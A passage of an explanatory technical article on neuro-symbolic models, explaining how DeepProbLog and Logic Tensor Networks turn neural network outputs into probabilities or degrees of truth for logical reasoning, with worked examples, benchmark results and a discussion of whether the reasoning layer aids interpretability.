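# Neuro-symbolic models with neural predicates: how DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks reason, and whether their reasoning layer makes them easier to inspect

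## The parts of a neuro-symbolic model

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to named statements. In one large family of these models, a neural network takes raw input such as a photograph and computes how probable, or how true, named statements are, such as "the image shows a 3" or "there is a pedestrian on the road". A layer of logic then derives a conclusion from those values. Two well-known examples are DeepProbLog, a programming language that treats the network's outputs as probabilities, and Logic Tensor Networks, which treat them as degrees of truth. Part of their appeal is that the statements have names a person can read, unlike the internal values of an ordinary network. Whether this makes the whole system easier to inspect depends on what the named statements come to mean in training, where the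 rules come from, and whether anyone can follow the reasoning.

The field developed without an agreed definition of a neuro-symbolic model. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, complain of an "alphabet soup" of systems and propose defining such a model as a logic plus a belief function. For each way of assigning values to the model's statements, the logic determines whether, or how far, a given formula holds, and the belief function, usually a neural network, gives that assignment a weight. Inference multiplies the formula's value by the weight and adds up the products over all assignments. Their table describes 26 systems in these terms, including DeepProbLog, whose statements are either true or false, and Logic Tensor Networks, whose statements can have truth values anywhere between 0 and 1.

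### Predicates, facts, rules and queries

A predicate is a named property or relation that holds or fails to hold of objects. In digit(image, 3), the predicate "digit" relates an image to a number. Some predicates take no objects at all and simply hold or fail to hold, like "burglary" in the small program that Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) use to introduce the logic behind DeepProbLog. Its core is two rules:

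```
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
```

The sign ":-" reads as "if", so the conclusion stands on the left and the condition on the right. A fact is a rule with no condition, so the line "burglary." asserts that there was a burglary. A query is a statement to be checked. To answer the query "alarm", the system works backwards from the conclusion, finding the rules with "alarm" on the left and checking whether the condition of either one holds. If "burglary" is among the facts, the query succeeds. If there are no facts, it fails, because logic programming treats any statement it cannot derive as false. Together, the two rules therefore mean that the alarm sounds if and only if there is a burglary or an earthquake.

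The full program has another rule, `calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X).` The comma means "and", and the variable X can stand for any object. To answer the query `calls(mary)`, the system replaces X with mary, a step called instantiation, and ignores anything in the program about John's hearing. Two rules with the same conclusion behave like "or", so someone who learns only that the alarm went off cannot tell which of the two conditions held. Much of the later trouble with neuro-symbolic models starts from this kind of ambiguity.

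### What a classifier's output numbers are

In the alarm program a fact is either there or not. A neural network supplies something less definite. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, and its last layer produces one raw score per class, which can be any real number. The usual way to turn scores s₁, …, sₙ into something that looks like a probability distribution is the softmax function:

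softmax(s)ᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each output lies between 0 and 1, and the outputs add up to 1. A yes-or-no question needs only a single score s, which the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) maps to the same range, so a score of 2.2 for "there is a red light" becomes 0.9. A neural predicate is a predicate whose value is computed this way by a network from raw input, instead of being written by a programmer.

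None of this arithmetic makes the network's probabilities correct. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that, for example, nine in ten of the images that get 0.9 for "red light" do contain one. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) notes that modern networks are often poorly calibrated straight after training and need a further adjustment. They are typically overconfident, though *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also cites evidence that some recent models, especially those without the convolutional filters of older vision networks, are among the best calibrated. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a classifier is useful. If half of all images contain a red light, a network that outputs 0.5 for every image is perfectly calibrated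 but doesn't help distinguish the images that contain one from those that don't. Checking the calibration of "red light" also requires a set of images in which someone has marked the red lights.

### From input to label

The shared design has two stages. First, a neural network called the concept extractor maps the input to values for a handful of concepts, which are intermediate variables that people have named. A top layer then computes the label, or final answer, from the concepts. The prediction is f(g(x)), where x is the input, g is the concept extractor and f is the top layer. In neuro-symbolic models, neural predicates serve as the concepts, and the top layer is a reasoning layer that applies explicit logical rules. These rules make up the background knowledge, which people usually write in advance.

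Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, use this two-stage form to describe both neuro-symbolic models and concept bottleneck models. Concept bottleneck models also predict named concepts first, but they usually learn the top layer, f, from data. Supplying rules means fixing f before training. Some neuro-symbolic systems learn f as well, so the two kinds of model are more similar than their separate literatures suggest.

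Systems differ in how their logic treats uncertain values. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that the differences vanish when the concept extractor is certain. If it puts all its weight on the digits 2 and 3, all the main designs give the sum 5, as ordinary logic would. If it puts less than full weight on the 2, probabilistic and fuzzy systems can return different answers. They also send different corrections back to the network during training, so the choice of logic affects what the network learns.

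### Two running examples

Digit addition is the standard toy problem, and Manhaeve and colleagues made it so. The input is a pair of handwritten digits from MNIST, a much-used collection of such images, and the label is their sum. An image of a 3 beside an image of a 5 carries the label 8 and nothing else. The background knowledge is one rule:

```
addition(ImageX, ImageY, Z) :-
    digit(ImageX, NX), digit(ImageY, NY), Z is NX + NY.
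```

The network behind "digit" has to learn to recognise single digits using only the sums as labels, because no training example states which digit an image shows. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, only one adds up to 0 and only one to 18, so those sums determine both digits, but a sum of 9 leaves ten possible pairs. Once the network can recognise digits, a program for adding longer numbers can use it without further training, which is one reason to separate perception from arithmetic.

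The driving rule comes from a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashboard-camera images. A car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light:

pedestrian ∨ red light ⇔ stop

Here ∨ means "or" and ⇔ means "if and only if". In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the concept extractor receives one image and returns 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The rule does not use the green light. With red at 0.9, any sensible reasoning layer will output "stop". The rule has the same form as the burglar alarm rule and is ambiguous in the same way. Its two yes-or-no concepts allow four combinations, and three of them lead to "stop", so the label alone is not enough to identify which of the three is correct.

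In both examples, the training data contain only inputs and final labels. Labels for the concepts themselves, known as concept supervision, are expensive because someone has to mark every pedestrian and every light in the images. Marconato and colleagues note that most neuro-symbolic systems therefore train without them, and the concepts become latent variables, which can take any values that produce the correct final labels. The training objective doesn't require the concept named "pedestrian" to correspond to pedestrians. When a model reaches correct labels through concepts with unintended meanings, researchers call the result a reasoning shortcut.

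### Four meanings of "easier to inspect"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers often call models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. For neuro-symbolic models, it helps to distinguish four: seeing the intermediate values, tracing an output back to them, predicting what the system will do, and correcting the system.

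Seeing the concepts is the least demanding form of inspection. For example, an engineer opens the driving system's log and reads "red light 0.9, pedestrian 0.2". Lipton's decomposability is a related but stricter standard, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A neuro-symbolic model can meet it from the concepts upwards, but the weights inside the concept extractor remain as opaque as in any other network. Visible concepts may also have played no part in the decision. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) discusses networks that output concepts and a label side by side. A user can read the concepts, but changing one does not change the label.

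Tracing means finding which concepts and rules produced a particular output. For example, the car stopped because "red light" had a high score and the rule is to stop at red lights. A trace is a faithful explanation if it reports the computation that actually took place. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) explicitly claim this faithfulness only for the symbolic step, since the trace does not explain how the network arrived at 0.9 for "red light". Tracing also requires the rules to be present when the system runs. Some methods use logic only as a penalty during training and discard it afterwards, so they have no symbolic steps to trace.

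Predicting requires more of the person. Under Lipton's notion of simulatability, someone should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) frame this as a test. The input is translated into the user's own terms, and the user's mental model produces an answer. The machine passes if its own answer, translated into the same terms, agrees with the user's. They consider passing the test necessary for interpretability but not sufficient.

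Concepts make the test far more manageable. A complete table of inputs and outputs for black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰, while the table for the driving rule needs four. But those four rows predict the label from the concepts. To predict what the car will do at a particular junction, someone must also predict what the concept extractor will output there, and the table doesn't help with that.

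Whether a model is interpretable also depends on who is inspecting it. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model that computes "exactly one of these two is true", which a researcher who can use a wider range of functions can reproduce, but a student who can reason only in weighted sums cannot. Lipton concluded from the limits of human attention that rules alone do not make a system interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

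Correcting a system means changing something inside it and getting a sensible change in its output. One option is to change a concept's value. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who sees that a model has mistaken an x-ray artefact for a bone spur. She corrects that value, and the predicted severity of the arthritis changes. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) also lists changing the connection between concepts and label, which is easy when the rules are written out. For example, an engineer who wants an emergency vehicle to pass red lights when no pedestrian is on the road can add an exception to the driving rule without changing the network. But the edited system may still behave badly. Koh and colleagues warn that interventions on predicted concepts should not lead to meaningful results when those concepts match the true ones poorly. The same applies to a new rule if its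 "pedestrian" predicate does not track pedestrians.

### The main positions

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) takes the most confident view, that neuro-symbolic models are interpretable by design because symbolic representations are "human-understandable by construction". Marra and colleagues agree only if the symbolic reasoning stays within bounded complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. Marconato and colleagues treat the condition on meaning as the main issue. They argue that interpretability depends on the concepts having the right connection to the world, which training on labels alone does not ensure. Koh and colleagues take a different approach, in which people label the concepts and the top layer is learned, so users can read and edit the concepts without anyone having written a rule.

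## DeepProbLog: network outputs as probabilities of facts

DeepProbLog treats a classifier's output as the probability that a fact holds. If the classifier outputs 0.8 for "this image shows a 0", the logic program uses that fact with probability 0.8. It would be simpler to pass on only the most likely digit as a plain fact, but that would discard the network's uncertainty and break training. A network learns by following the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each weight would change the final error, and a tiny change in a weight almost never changes which digit is most likely.

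Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built this design by starting from an existing probabilistic logic language, ProbLog, and letting a neural network supply some of its probabilities. Much earlier work had instead tried to imitate logical reasoning inside a neural network. The meaning of ProbLog programs and the method for answering queries carried over almost unchanged. In their longer 2019 paper, Manhaeve and colleagues argue that probability makes the combination simpler because it gives training an obvious target, which is to make the observed answers as probable as possible. van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022), in *A-NeSI*, point out another advantage, that every statement in a probabilistic logic is still either true or false, so all the equivalences of classical logic hold. Not all of them hold in the fuzzy logics behind systems like Logic Tensor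 Networks.

### Probabilistic facts and possible worlds

In ProbLog a fact can carry a probability, written in front of it. The burglar alarm program has four such facts:

```
0.1 :: burglary.
0.2 :: earthquake.
0.5 :: hears_alarm(mary).
0.4 :: hears_alarm(john).
```

The rules stay as they were: a burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm, and anyone who hears the alarm calls. Each probabilistic fact behaves like the toss of a biased coin, independent of the other tosses. Once all four coins have landed, some facts hold and the others do not, and the rules determine everything else. The outcome is a possible world, and four facts allow 2⁴ = 16 of them. If F is the set of facts that hold in a world, and pᵢ is the probability of fact fᵢ, the probability of that world is

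P(w_F) = ∏ pᵢ (over the facts in F) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ) (over the facts not in F)

Take the world with a burglary and no earthquake, in which Mary hears the alarm and John does not. Its probability is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024. In this world the rules also make "alarm" and "calls(mary)" true. The probability of a query q is the total probability of the worlds that contain it:

P(q) = Σ P(w_F) (over every F for which q holds in w_F)

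For the query "calls(mary)", whether John hears the alarm makes no difference, which leaves eight combinations of the other three facts. Mary calls in the three where she hears an alarm set off by an earthquake alone (0.09), a burglary alone (0.04), or both (0.01). The query's probability is their sum, 0.14.

This calculation is an instance of weighted model counting. In logic, a model of a formula is an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes the formula true. Model counting finds how many such assignments exist, and the weighted version adds up their probabilities.

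Summing the probabilities of the worlds in which the alarm goes off gives 0.28. Adding up the rules instead, with 0.1 for burglary and 0.2 for earthquake, would give 0.3, because the worlds with both events would count twice. Much of the computational difficulty with DeepProbLog comes from avoiding this double counting in programs where thousands of derivations overlap.

### Neural annotated disjunctions

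Independent coin tosses do not suit digits, since an image should show exactly one of them. For such choices ProbLog has the annotated disjunction, a list of alternatives with probabilities that add up to at most 1:

```
0.4 :: earthquake(mild); 0.2 :: earthquake(severe).
```

At most one of the two happens, and with the remaining probability of 0.4 there is no earthquake at all. DeepProbLog's addition to the language is a version of this in which a network fills in the numbers:

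```
nn(m_digit, [X], Y, [0,...,9]) :: digit(X, Y).
```

Here "nn" marks a neural annotated disjunction, m_digit names the network, X is the input image, and Y ranges over the digits 0 to 9. For each image, DeepProbLog runs the network once and replaces the line with ten alternatives, p₀ :: digit(image, 0) through p₉ :: digit(image, 9), where p₀ to p₉ are the softmax outputs. The result is an ordinary ProbLog program. Yes-or-no predicates such as "red light" can use a shorter form, the neural fact, which takes its probability from a single sigmoid output.

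The network can have any architecture as long as its outputs form a probability distribution. The logic has no access to the network's weights, nor the network to the rules. The definition doesn't require the probabilities to be well calibrated, so an overconfident 0.99 enters the calculation unchanged.

The connection also runs in only one direction. In *Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems*, Hinnerichs, Manhaeve and colleagues (2024) point out that an ordinary logical predicate answers queries in either direction, while "digit" can map an image to a number but cannot produce an image for a given number. This limits inspection, because someone who wants to know what the predicate counts as a 4 has to feed it images and look at the outputs. They address this by building the predicate around a learned prototype for each digit, from which the system can generate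 example images.

### Answering a query

Suppose image a shows a 0, image b shows a 1, and the query is whether they add up to 1. In the worked example that Manhaeve and colleagues give, the calculation begins by instantiating the program for this query. DeepProbLog keeps only what could help to prove it. No digit above 1 can be part of a sum of 1, so the alternatives from 2 to 9 disappear. Next, the network runs on both images and supplies the probabilities:

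```
0.8 :: digit(a,0); 0.1 :: digit(a,1).
0.2 :: digit(b,0); 0.6 :: digit(b,1).
addition(a,b,1) :- digit(a,0), digit(b,1).
addition(a,b,1) :- digit(a,1), digit(b,0).
```

The probabilities for each image no longer add up to 1, because the network also assigned some probability to the digits that the program dropped.

The system then rewrites the program as a single formula, which is true exactly when the query is:

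(digit(a,0) ∧ digit(b,1)) ∨ (digit(a,1) ∧ digit(b,0))

where ∧ means "and". The fourth step, knowledge compilation, turns this formula into a sentential decision diagram, a graph of "and" and "or" nodes that obeys two restrictions. The branches under an "and" never share a variable, so multiplying their probabilities is legitimate. The branches under an "or" can never be true together, so adding their probabilities counts nothing twice. In the alarm program, for example, compilation has to replace "burglary or earthquake" with something like "burglary, or an earthquake without a burglary", which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The digit formula needs less work, since an image cannot be both a 0 and a 1.

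Finally, every "and" becomes a multiplication, every "or" becomes an addition, and the probabilities go in at the bottom. The result is an arithmetic circuit:

P(sum is 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50

If the sum is 1, the pair (0, 1) has a probability of 0.48/0.50, or 96 per cent, and the pair (1, 0) has the remaining 4 per cent. Researchers in probabilistic logic call the most likely assignment the "most probable explanation" of an answer, but it can still be wrong because the probabilities come from the network.

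### How the sum trains the digit classifier

Write a₀ and a₁ for the network's outputs on the first image and b₀ and b₁ for those on the second. The circuit computes P = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀, and its derivatives are

- ∂P/∂a₀ = b₁ = 0.6
- ∂P/∂a₁ = b₀ = 0.2
- ∂P/∂b₀ = a₁ = 0.1
- ∂P/∂b₁ = a₀ = 0.8

Raising the probability that the second image is a 1 increases the probability of the sum the most, because the network already assigns a fairly high probability to the first image being a 0. DeepProbLog computes these derivatives in the same pass through the circuit as the probability itself. Each node carries a pair (p, ∇p), a probability and its gradient. Addition nodes add both parts, and multiplication nodes follow the product rule, so (p, ∇p) times (q, ∇q) is (pq, q∇p + p∇q).

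The training loss is −log P, which is zero when the correct sum has probability 1 and grows as that probability falls. For any weight θ in the network, the chain rule joins the logical and neural parts:

dL/dθ = (∂L/∂P) × Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ) × (∂pᵢ/∂θ)

The circuit provides the middle factor, and ordinary backpropagation provides the last one. The same network reads both images here, so its weights receive the sum of the two contributions.

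The derivative of the loss with respect to a digit's raw score, before the softmax, is the network's current probability for that digit minus the digit's probability given the correct sum. In the example, for the first image and the digit 0, this is 0.8 − 0.96 = −0.16, so training raises the score. For the digit 1 it is 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06, so training lowers it. The scores for 2 to 9 also fall, since none of those digits is compatible with a sum of 1. The effect is the same as if someone had labelled the first image "96 per cent a 0, 4 per cent a 1", but here the label is computed from the rule, the correct sum and the network's own predictions.

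A label made in this way can be wrong. If the network had instead initially favoured 1 for the first image and 0 for the second, the sum would have had the same probability of 0.50, and training would have strengthened the wrong reading. In digit addition, other examples correct this. A pair that sums to 0 can only be two 0s, and once the network recognises 0s, it can use pairs that sum to 1 to identify 1s, and so on for larger digits.

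The driving rule helps less. If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. The derivative of this result is 0.8 with respect to the red-light probability and 0.1 with respect to the pedestrian probability. If the image shows a pedestrian and no red light, training on the label "stop" therefore mostly raises the red-light probability, which is already too high.

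### Addition with few labels and with noisy ones

The main experiments of Manhaeve and colleagues compare DeepProbLog with a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, that maps the images directly to a sum. The figures are average accuracies on test images:

| Task | Training examples | Neural baseline | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
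| One-digit numbers | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| One-digit numbers | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

DeepProbLog's advantage on one-digit numbers is modest with plenty of data but large when data are scarce, because the baseline has to learn roughly 100 combinations of digits while DeepProbLog's network only has to tell ten digits apart. By design, only DeepProbLog is given the definition of addition, so the gap measures how much that definition helps. The 67.2 per cent average with 300 examples has a standard deviation of 25 points across runs, so some runs did far worse than others.

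In a more telling result, a digit network trained only on one-digit sums reached 93.4 per cent when placed unchanged in the program for two-digit numbers. In 2018 Manhaeve and colleagues had already trained on one-digit numbers and tested on three-digit ones, a change of input length that their baseline could not handle. The "digit" predicate had evidently become something close to a digit recogniser, not just a component that worked inside one program.

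For the noise experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced a fraction of the training sums with random numbers from 0 to 18. With 60 per cent of the labels corrupted, the baseline fell to 52.7 per cent accuracy and DeepProbLog only to 92.9. At 80 per cent corruption, the figures were 8.8 and 46.4. They then allowed for bad labels by adding a probabilistic fact, `t(0.2) :: noisy`, and using two rules for addition instead of one. The probability of `noisy` starts at 0.2 and is learned alongside the network's weights. If `noisy` holds, the program treats the label as a random draw from the 19 equally likely sums; otherwise, it adds the two digits as before. Accuracy at 80 per cent corruption rose to 73.2 per cent, and the learned probability of `noisy` was 0.803. With an explicit program, a person can express the suspicion that some labels are random as a short change to the code, and can compare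 the learned probability with the true rate.

### Filling holes in programs

Manhaeve and colleagues also report experiments in program induction, which means learning programs from examples. The experiments are narrower than the term suggests, because a person writes most of the program and a network learns only the missing part. The training data consist only of the program's inputs and final outputs. For sorting, the program is bubble sort, which passes repeatedly through a list and compares neighbouring numbers, and the network learns to decide whether to swap two neighbours.

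The experiments compare DeepProbLog with differentiable Forth, an earlier system that fills holes in programs written in the language Forth. Both systems sorted perfectly after training on lists of two or three numbers. After training on lists of four, differentiable Forth sorted 49 per cent of eight-number lists and 21 per cent of 64-number lists correctly. DeepProbLog scored 100 per cent on both, and continued to do so with training lists of up to six numbers. With training lists of three, DeepProbLog reached full accuracy in 14 seconds, while differentiable Forth took 160 seconds on a graphics processor. The systems were about equal on the other two tasks. Both learned to add digit by digit, including carrying, without error. On short arithmetic problems in English, DeepProbLog reached 96.5 per cent and differentiable Forth 96 per cent.

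### Runs that learned the wrong predicates

Three further experiments in the same paper went less smoothly, and they matter more for inspection than the high scores do. In one, each example consisted of three digit images, and the network was told only that the first two digits add up to the third. It soon collapsed to classifying every image as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. Manhaeve and colleagues prevented this by adding a penalty for predicting too few different digits. The network still collapsed when the penalty had a low weight, sometimes learned the right digits at a medium weight, and did so consistently at a high weight.

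In another experiment, two networks received a picture of two coins and each classified one coin as heads or tails. The label gave only whether the coins showed the same side. The networks' outputs still match every label if both networks swap heads and tails, or if the networks swap coins. Out of 100 runs without extra labels, 56 failed to solve the task, 11 found the intended solution and 33 found one of the equivalent ones. Adding ten examples in which one of the coins was also labelled heads or tails raised the share of intended solutions to 92 per cent.

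The last was a simplified poker game with one hidden card, where the labels gave the chance of each result. In six of ten runs, the network learned to recognise all the cards, and the program recovered the distribution of the hidden card almost exactly (for example, 0.396 for a queen, when the true value was 0.4). In the other four runs, the network swapped some cards, such as queens and aces, or merged queens with kings, even though a tenth of the examples revealed the hidden card.

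These results are old. The 2018 digit network had about 44,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and recognising MNIST digits was not a hard problem even then. The experiments show that labels for a logic program's output can train the network that supplies the probabilities of its facts. DeepProbLog's main weakness is the amount of computation that weighted model counting requires. Longer numbers expose this weakness, so later work has mostly kept the addition task and made the numbers longer.

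### The cost of exact counting

van Krieken and colleagues use sums to show how the work grows with the number of digits. There are 6 ways to make 13 from two digits and 64 ways to make 135 from two numbers of up to two digits. Each extra digit multiplies the number of possibilities by about ten, so 15-digit numbers would require going through about 10¹⁵ possibilities for every query, and training involves a great many queries.

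Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard in general. Problems in #P ask how many solutions there are, while problems in the better-known class NP ask whether there is any solution. No one knows an efficient method for the hard problems in either class, and counting is believed to be harder. Compilation moves this difficulty into building the circuit, which is #P-hard, as Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) explain in *KLay*. Evaluating the finished circuit takes time proportional to its size, but the circuit may be exponentially large. Valentin, Werner and colleagues (2025) add in *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* that the formula can grow exponentially even before compilation, since it has to list the ways of proving the query.

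DeepProbLog saves computation by compiling each circuit once and evaluating it many times. The circuit for "these two images add up to 8" has the same shape whatever the images are, so the one-digit task needs only 19 circuits, one for each sum. Manhaeve and colleagues report that instantiating and compiling took 0.01 seconds per one-digit addition, and running the network and circuit took 0.002 seconds. For the poker program, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. They concluded that the system could not yet handle problems such as completing a large knowledge base.

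An exact calculation can avoid this tenfold growth for addition. A person who adds in columns only has to know whether the previous column produced a carry. The calculation can do the same with probabilities, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of digits. The worst-case result applies to rules in general, where a solver is not guaranteed to find such a shortcut, and one may not exist.

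### Cheaper ways to count

Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024), in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, describe avoiding the worst case either by restricting the logic to formulas whose solutions are easy to count or by accepting an approximate answer. Exact counting can also be made faster, which helps in practice but doesn't change the worst case.

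KLay makes circuit evaluation faster. Circuits are irregular graphs, and graphics processors work best on large regular blocks of numbers, so many earlier systems evaluated circuits node by node on the main processor. Maene and colleagues sort the nodes into layers that the hardware can compute in parallel, and merge identical pieces that occur in several circuits. They report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude, with exactly the same probabilities. KLay needs a compiled circuit to start from, so it can't help when compilation fails.

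According to *Scallop* (2023), the language Scallop began as an attempt to make DeepProbLog's approach scale by using Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog that benefits from decades of database engineering, and by approximating the probabilities. In its "top-k proofs" mode, Scallop keeps only the k most probable proofs of an answer and computes the answer's probability from those. With k = 1, the earlier example keeps 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and drops the 0.02, which hardly matters. Early in training, dropping proofs can matter a great deal. An untrained network gives every digit a probability of about 0.1, so the ten pairs that add up to 9 are about equally likely, and a small k discards most of them, possibly including the right one. The discarded pairs then receive no gradient from that example.

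The savings depend on the task. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) compares the training time per example of several systems on the same tasks. On one-digit addition, DeepProbLog took 5.8 milliseconds and Scallop 6.5. On a task with more objects and relations, deciding whether a picture contains a red shape above a blue circle, DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds and Scallop 13.

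A-NeSI replaces the count with a neural network that learns to approximate it. Van Krieken and colleagues generate this network's training data from the rules alone: they draw random digit probabilities, draw digits from them, and compute the sum with the real addition function. The network then predicts sums from digit probabilities, and the gradient for the digit classifier flows back through it. This gradient is biased wherever the approximation is inexact, but they report learning to add 15-digit numbers, whereas competing systems had handled at most four digits.

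Whether A-NeSI makes the model harder to inspect depends on how it predicts. If it takes the most likely digits and applies the real rules to them, the trace from digits to sum is as faithful as before. The imitating network can also predict the sum directly, but then the rules play no part in computing that answer. An explanation that cites them would not be faithful, even if a second network supplies plausible digits to go with the sum.

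Valentin and colleagues return to exact counting with a system called DPNL, which never writes out the full formula. It fixes one digit at a time and consults a procedure, the "oracle", that checks whether the digits fixed so far already settle the query. If the query is whether two images sum to 1 and the first digit is set to 5, the oracle returns "no", and the search skips all ten values of the second digit. Oracles can come automatically from many logic programs, but the efficient one for addition took advantage of knowledge of how addition works. Valentin and colleagues compared the systems on the same hardware, with one pass through the training data and a limit of six hours per run. The table gives the test accuracy for sums of two numbers of the stated length:

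| System | 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (exact) | 95.6% | 91.0% | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL (exact) | 95.5% | 91.2% | 87.9% | 82.6% |
| Scallop (top-k proofs) | 95.1% | 82.6% | 75.2% | timed out |
| A-NeSI (with explanations) | 95.1% | 89.5% | 77.1% | 65.8% |

DPNL's accuracy declines because errors on individual pairs of digits accumulate. A system that gets one pair right 95.5 per cent of the time should get four pairs right about 83 per cent of the time, and DPNL gets 82.6. A-NeSI and Scallop fall well below that figure, and Scallop's results also vary widely between runs. Their approximations therefore seem to have harmed what the digit classifier learned. But A-NeSI's result conflicts with the claim of van Krieken and colleagues that it matches exact inference. A-NeSI has to train an additional network, so a single pass through the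 data with shared settings may not have been enough.

DPNL's exact reasoning still takes roughly ten times longer with each added digit. The time per example rises from 0.001 seconds for one digit to 0.01, 0.11 and 1.25 seconds for two, three and four, while A-NeSI stays below 0.04 seconds throughout. Valentin and colleagues therefore also offer a version that can stop early, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability and tightens them as it searches. With a limit of 0.05 seconds per query, it reached 83.5 per cent accuracy on four-digit numbers, about the same as the full search. A user can either set the acceptable error and wait, or set a time limit and use the bounds to see how large the error could be. Top-k proofs and A-NeSI's imitating network offer no such guarantee.

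## Logic Tensor Networks: network outputs as degrees of truth

Exact counting takes a lot of computation because the probability of "A or B" depends on how A and B overlap. Logic Tensor Networks avoid this by using a logic in which the value of every formula is a differentiable function of the values of its parts alone. If "red light" has the value 0.9 and "pedestrian" has the value 0.2, a fixed calculation gives the value of "red light or pedestrian", regardless of what the two statements are about. Gradients can then pass through the logic as they do through any other network layer.

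The values are degrees of truth, an idea from fuzzy logic, which suits vague statements. For example, a man known to be exactly 1.80 metres tall might be "tall" to degree 0.7. Whether an image shows a red light is hardly vague in this sense, since the light is either there or not and the network's output merely reflects uncertainty about which. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020), the main account of the system, describes a formula's value as the system's degree of confidence that the formula is true. The numbers are hard to interpret because they mostly express uncertainty, while the arithmetic behind them comes from a theory of vagueness.

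### Real Logic

Real Logic, the language of Logic Tensor Networks, has the usual ingredients of first-order logic: names for objects, variables, functions, predicates, connectives such as "and", and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). A grounding, written G, ties each symbol to numbers:

- An object becomes a tensor, which is an array of numbers. A handwritten digit is a 28 by 28 array of brightness values.
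- A variable becomes a finite list of tensors, such as the 32 image pairs in a training batch.
- A function becomes a function from tensors to tensors.
- A predicate becomes a function from tensors to a number between 0 and 1, usually a neural network.

The predicate "digit" is again a convolutional network ending in a softmax. Badreddine and colleagues use the softmax so that raising the output for one digit lowers the outputs for the others, but they do not treat these outputs as a probability distribution.

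Because a variable is a list, "for all images" means "for all images in the list", so the statement's truth value can change from one batch of images to the next. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) point this out for this whole family of systems in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*.

For the connectives, Badreddine and colleagues recommend the product operators. If a and b are the truth values of two formulas, then

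- not A: 1 − a
- A and B: ab
- A or B: a + b − ab
- if A then B: 1 − a + ab

When a and b are exactly 0 or 1, these reproduce ordinary logic. The quantifiers have to combine a whole list of values a₁, …, aₙ, and for this Real Logic uses generalised means:

- there exists: ((1/n) Σ aᵢᵖ)^(1/p)
- for all: 1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p, which is at least 1, sets how strict the quantifier is. As p grows, "there exists" approaches the largest value in the list and "for all" approaches the smallest. Suppose a statement holds of three images to degrees 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3:

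| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| There exists | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

With p = 1 both quantifiers are plain averages, so "all" and "some" mean the same thing. A person who reads that a rule holds for all images to degree 0.7 needs to know p to infer anything about exceptions from that number. Badreddine and colleagues treat this dependence on p as an advantage, because a rule-writer can choose a low p for rules that tolerate exceptions and a high p for rules that don't.

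### Training: satisfying a knowledge base

A knowledge base K is a set of formulas, and training looks for the network weights θ that make the formulas as true as possible overall:

θ* = argmax SatAgg G_θ(φ) (over the formulas φ in K)

SatAgg is another aggregation, usually the "for all" mean with p = 2, and the training loss is 1 − SatAgg. Labelled examples are also written as formulas. The loss treats "image 1 shows a nine", a formula about one object, the same way as "no crab is both blue and orange", a formula about all objects.

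For digit addition the knowledge base is a single formula:

∀ (x, y, n) ∃ d₁, d₂ with d₁ + d₂ = n: digit(x, d₁) ∧ digit(y, d₂)

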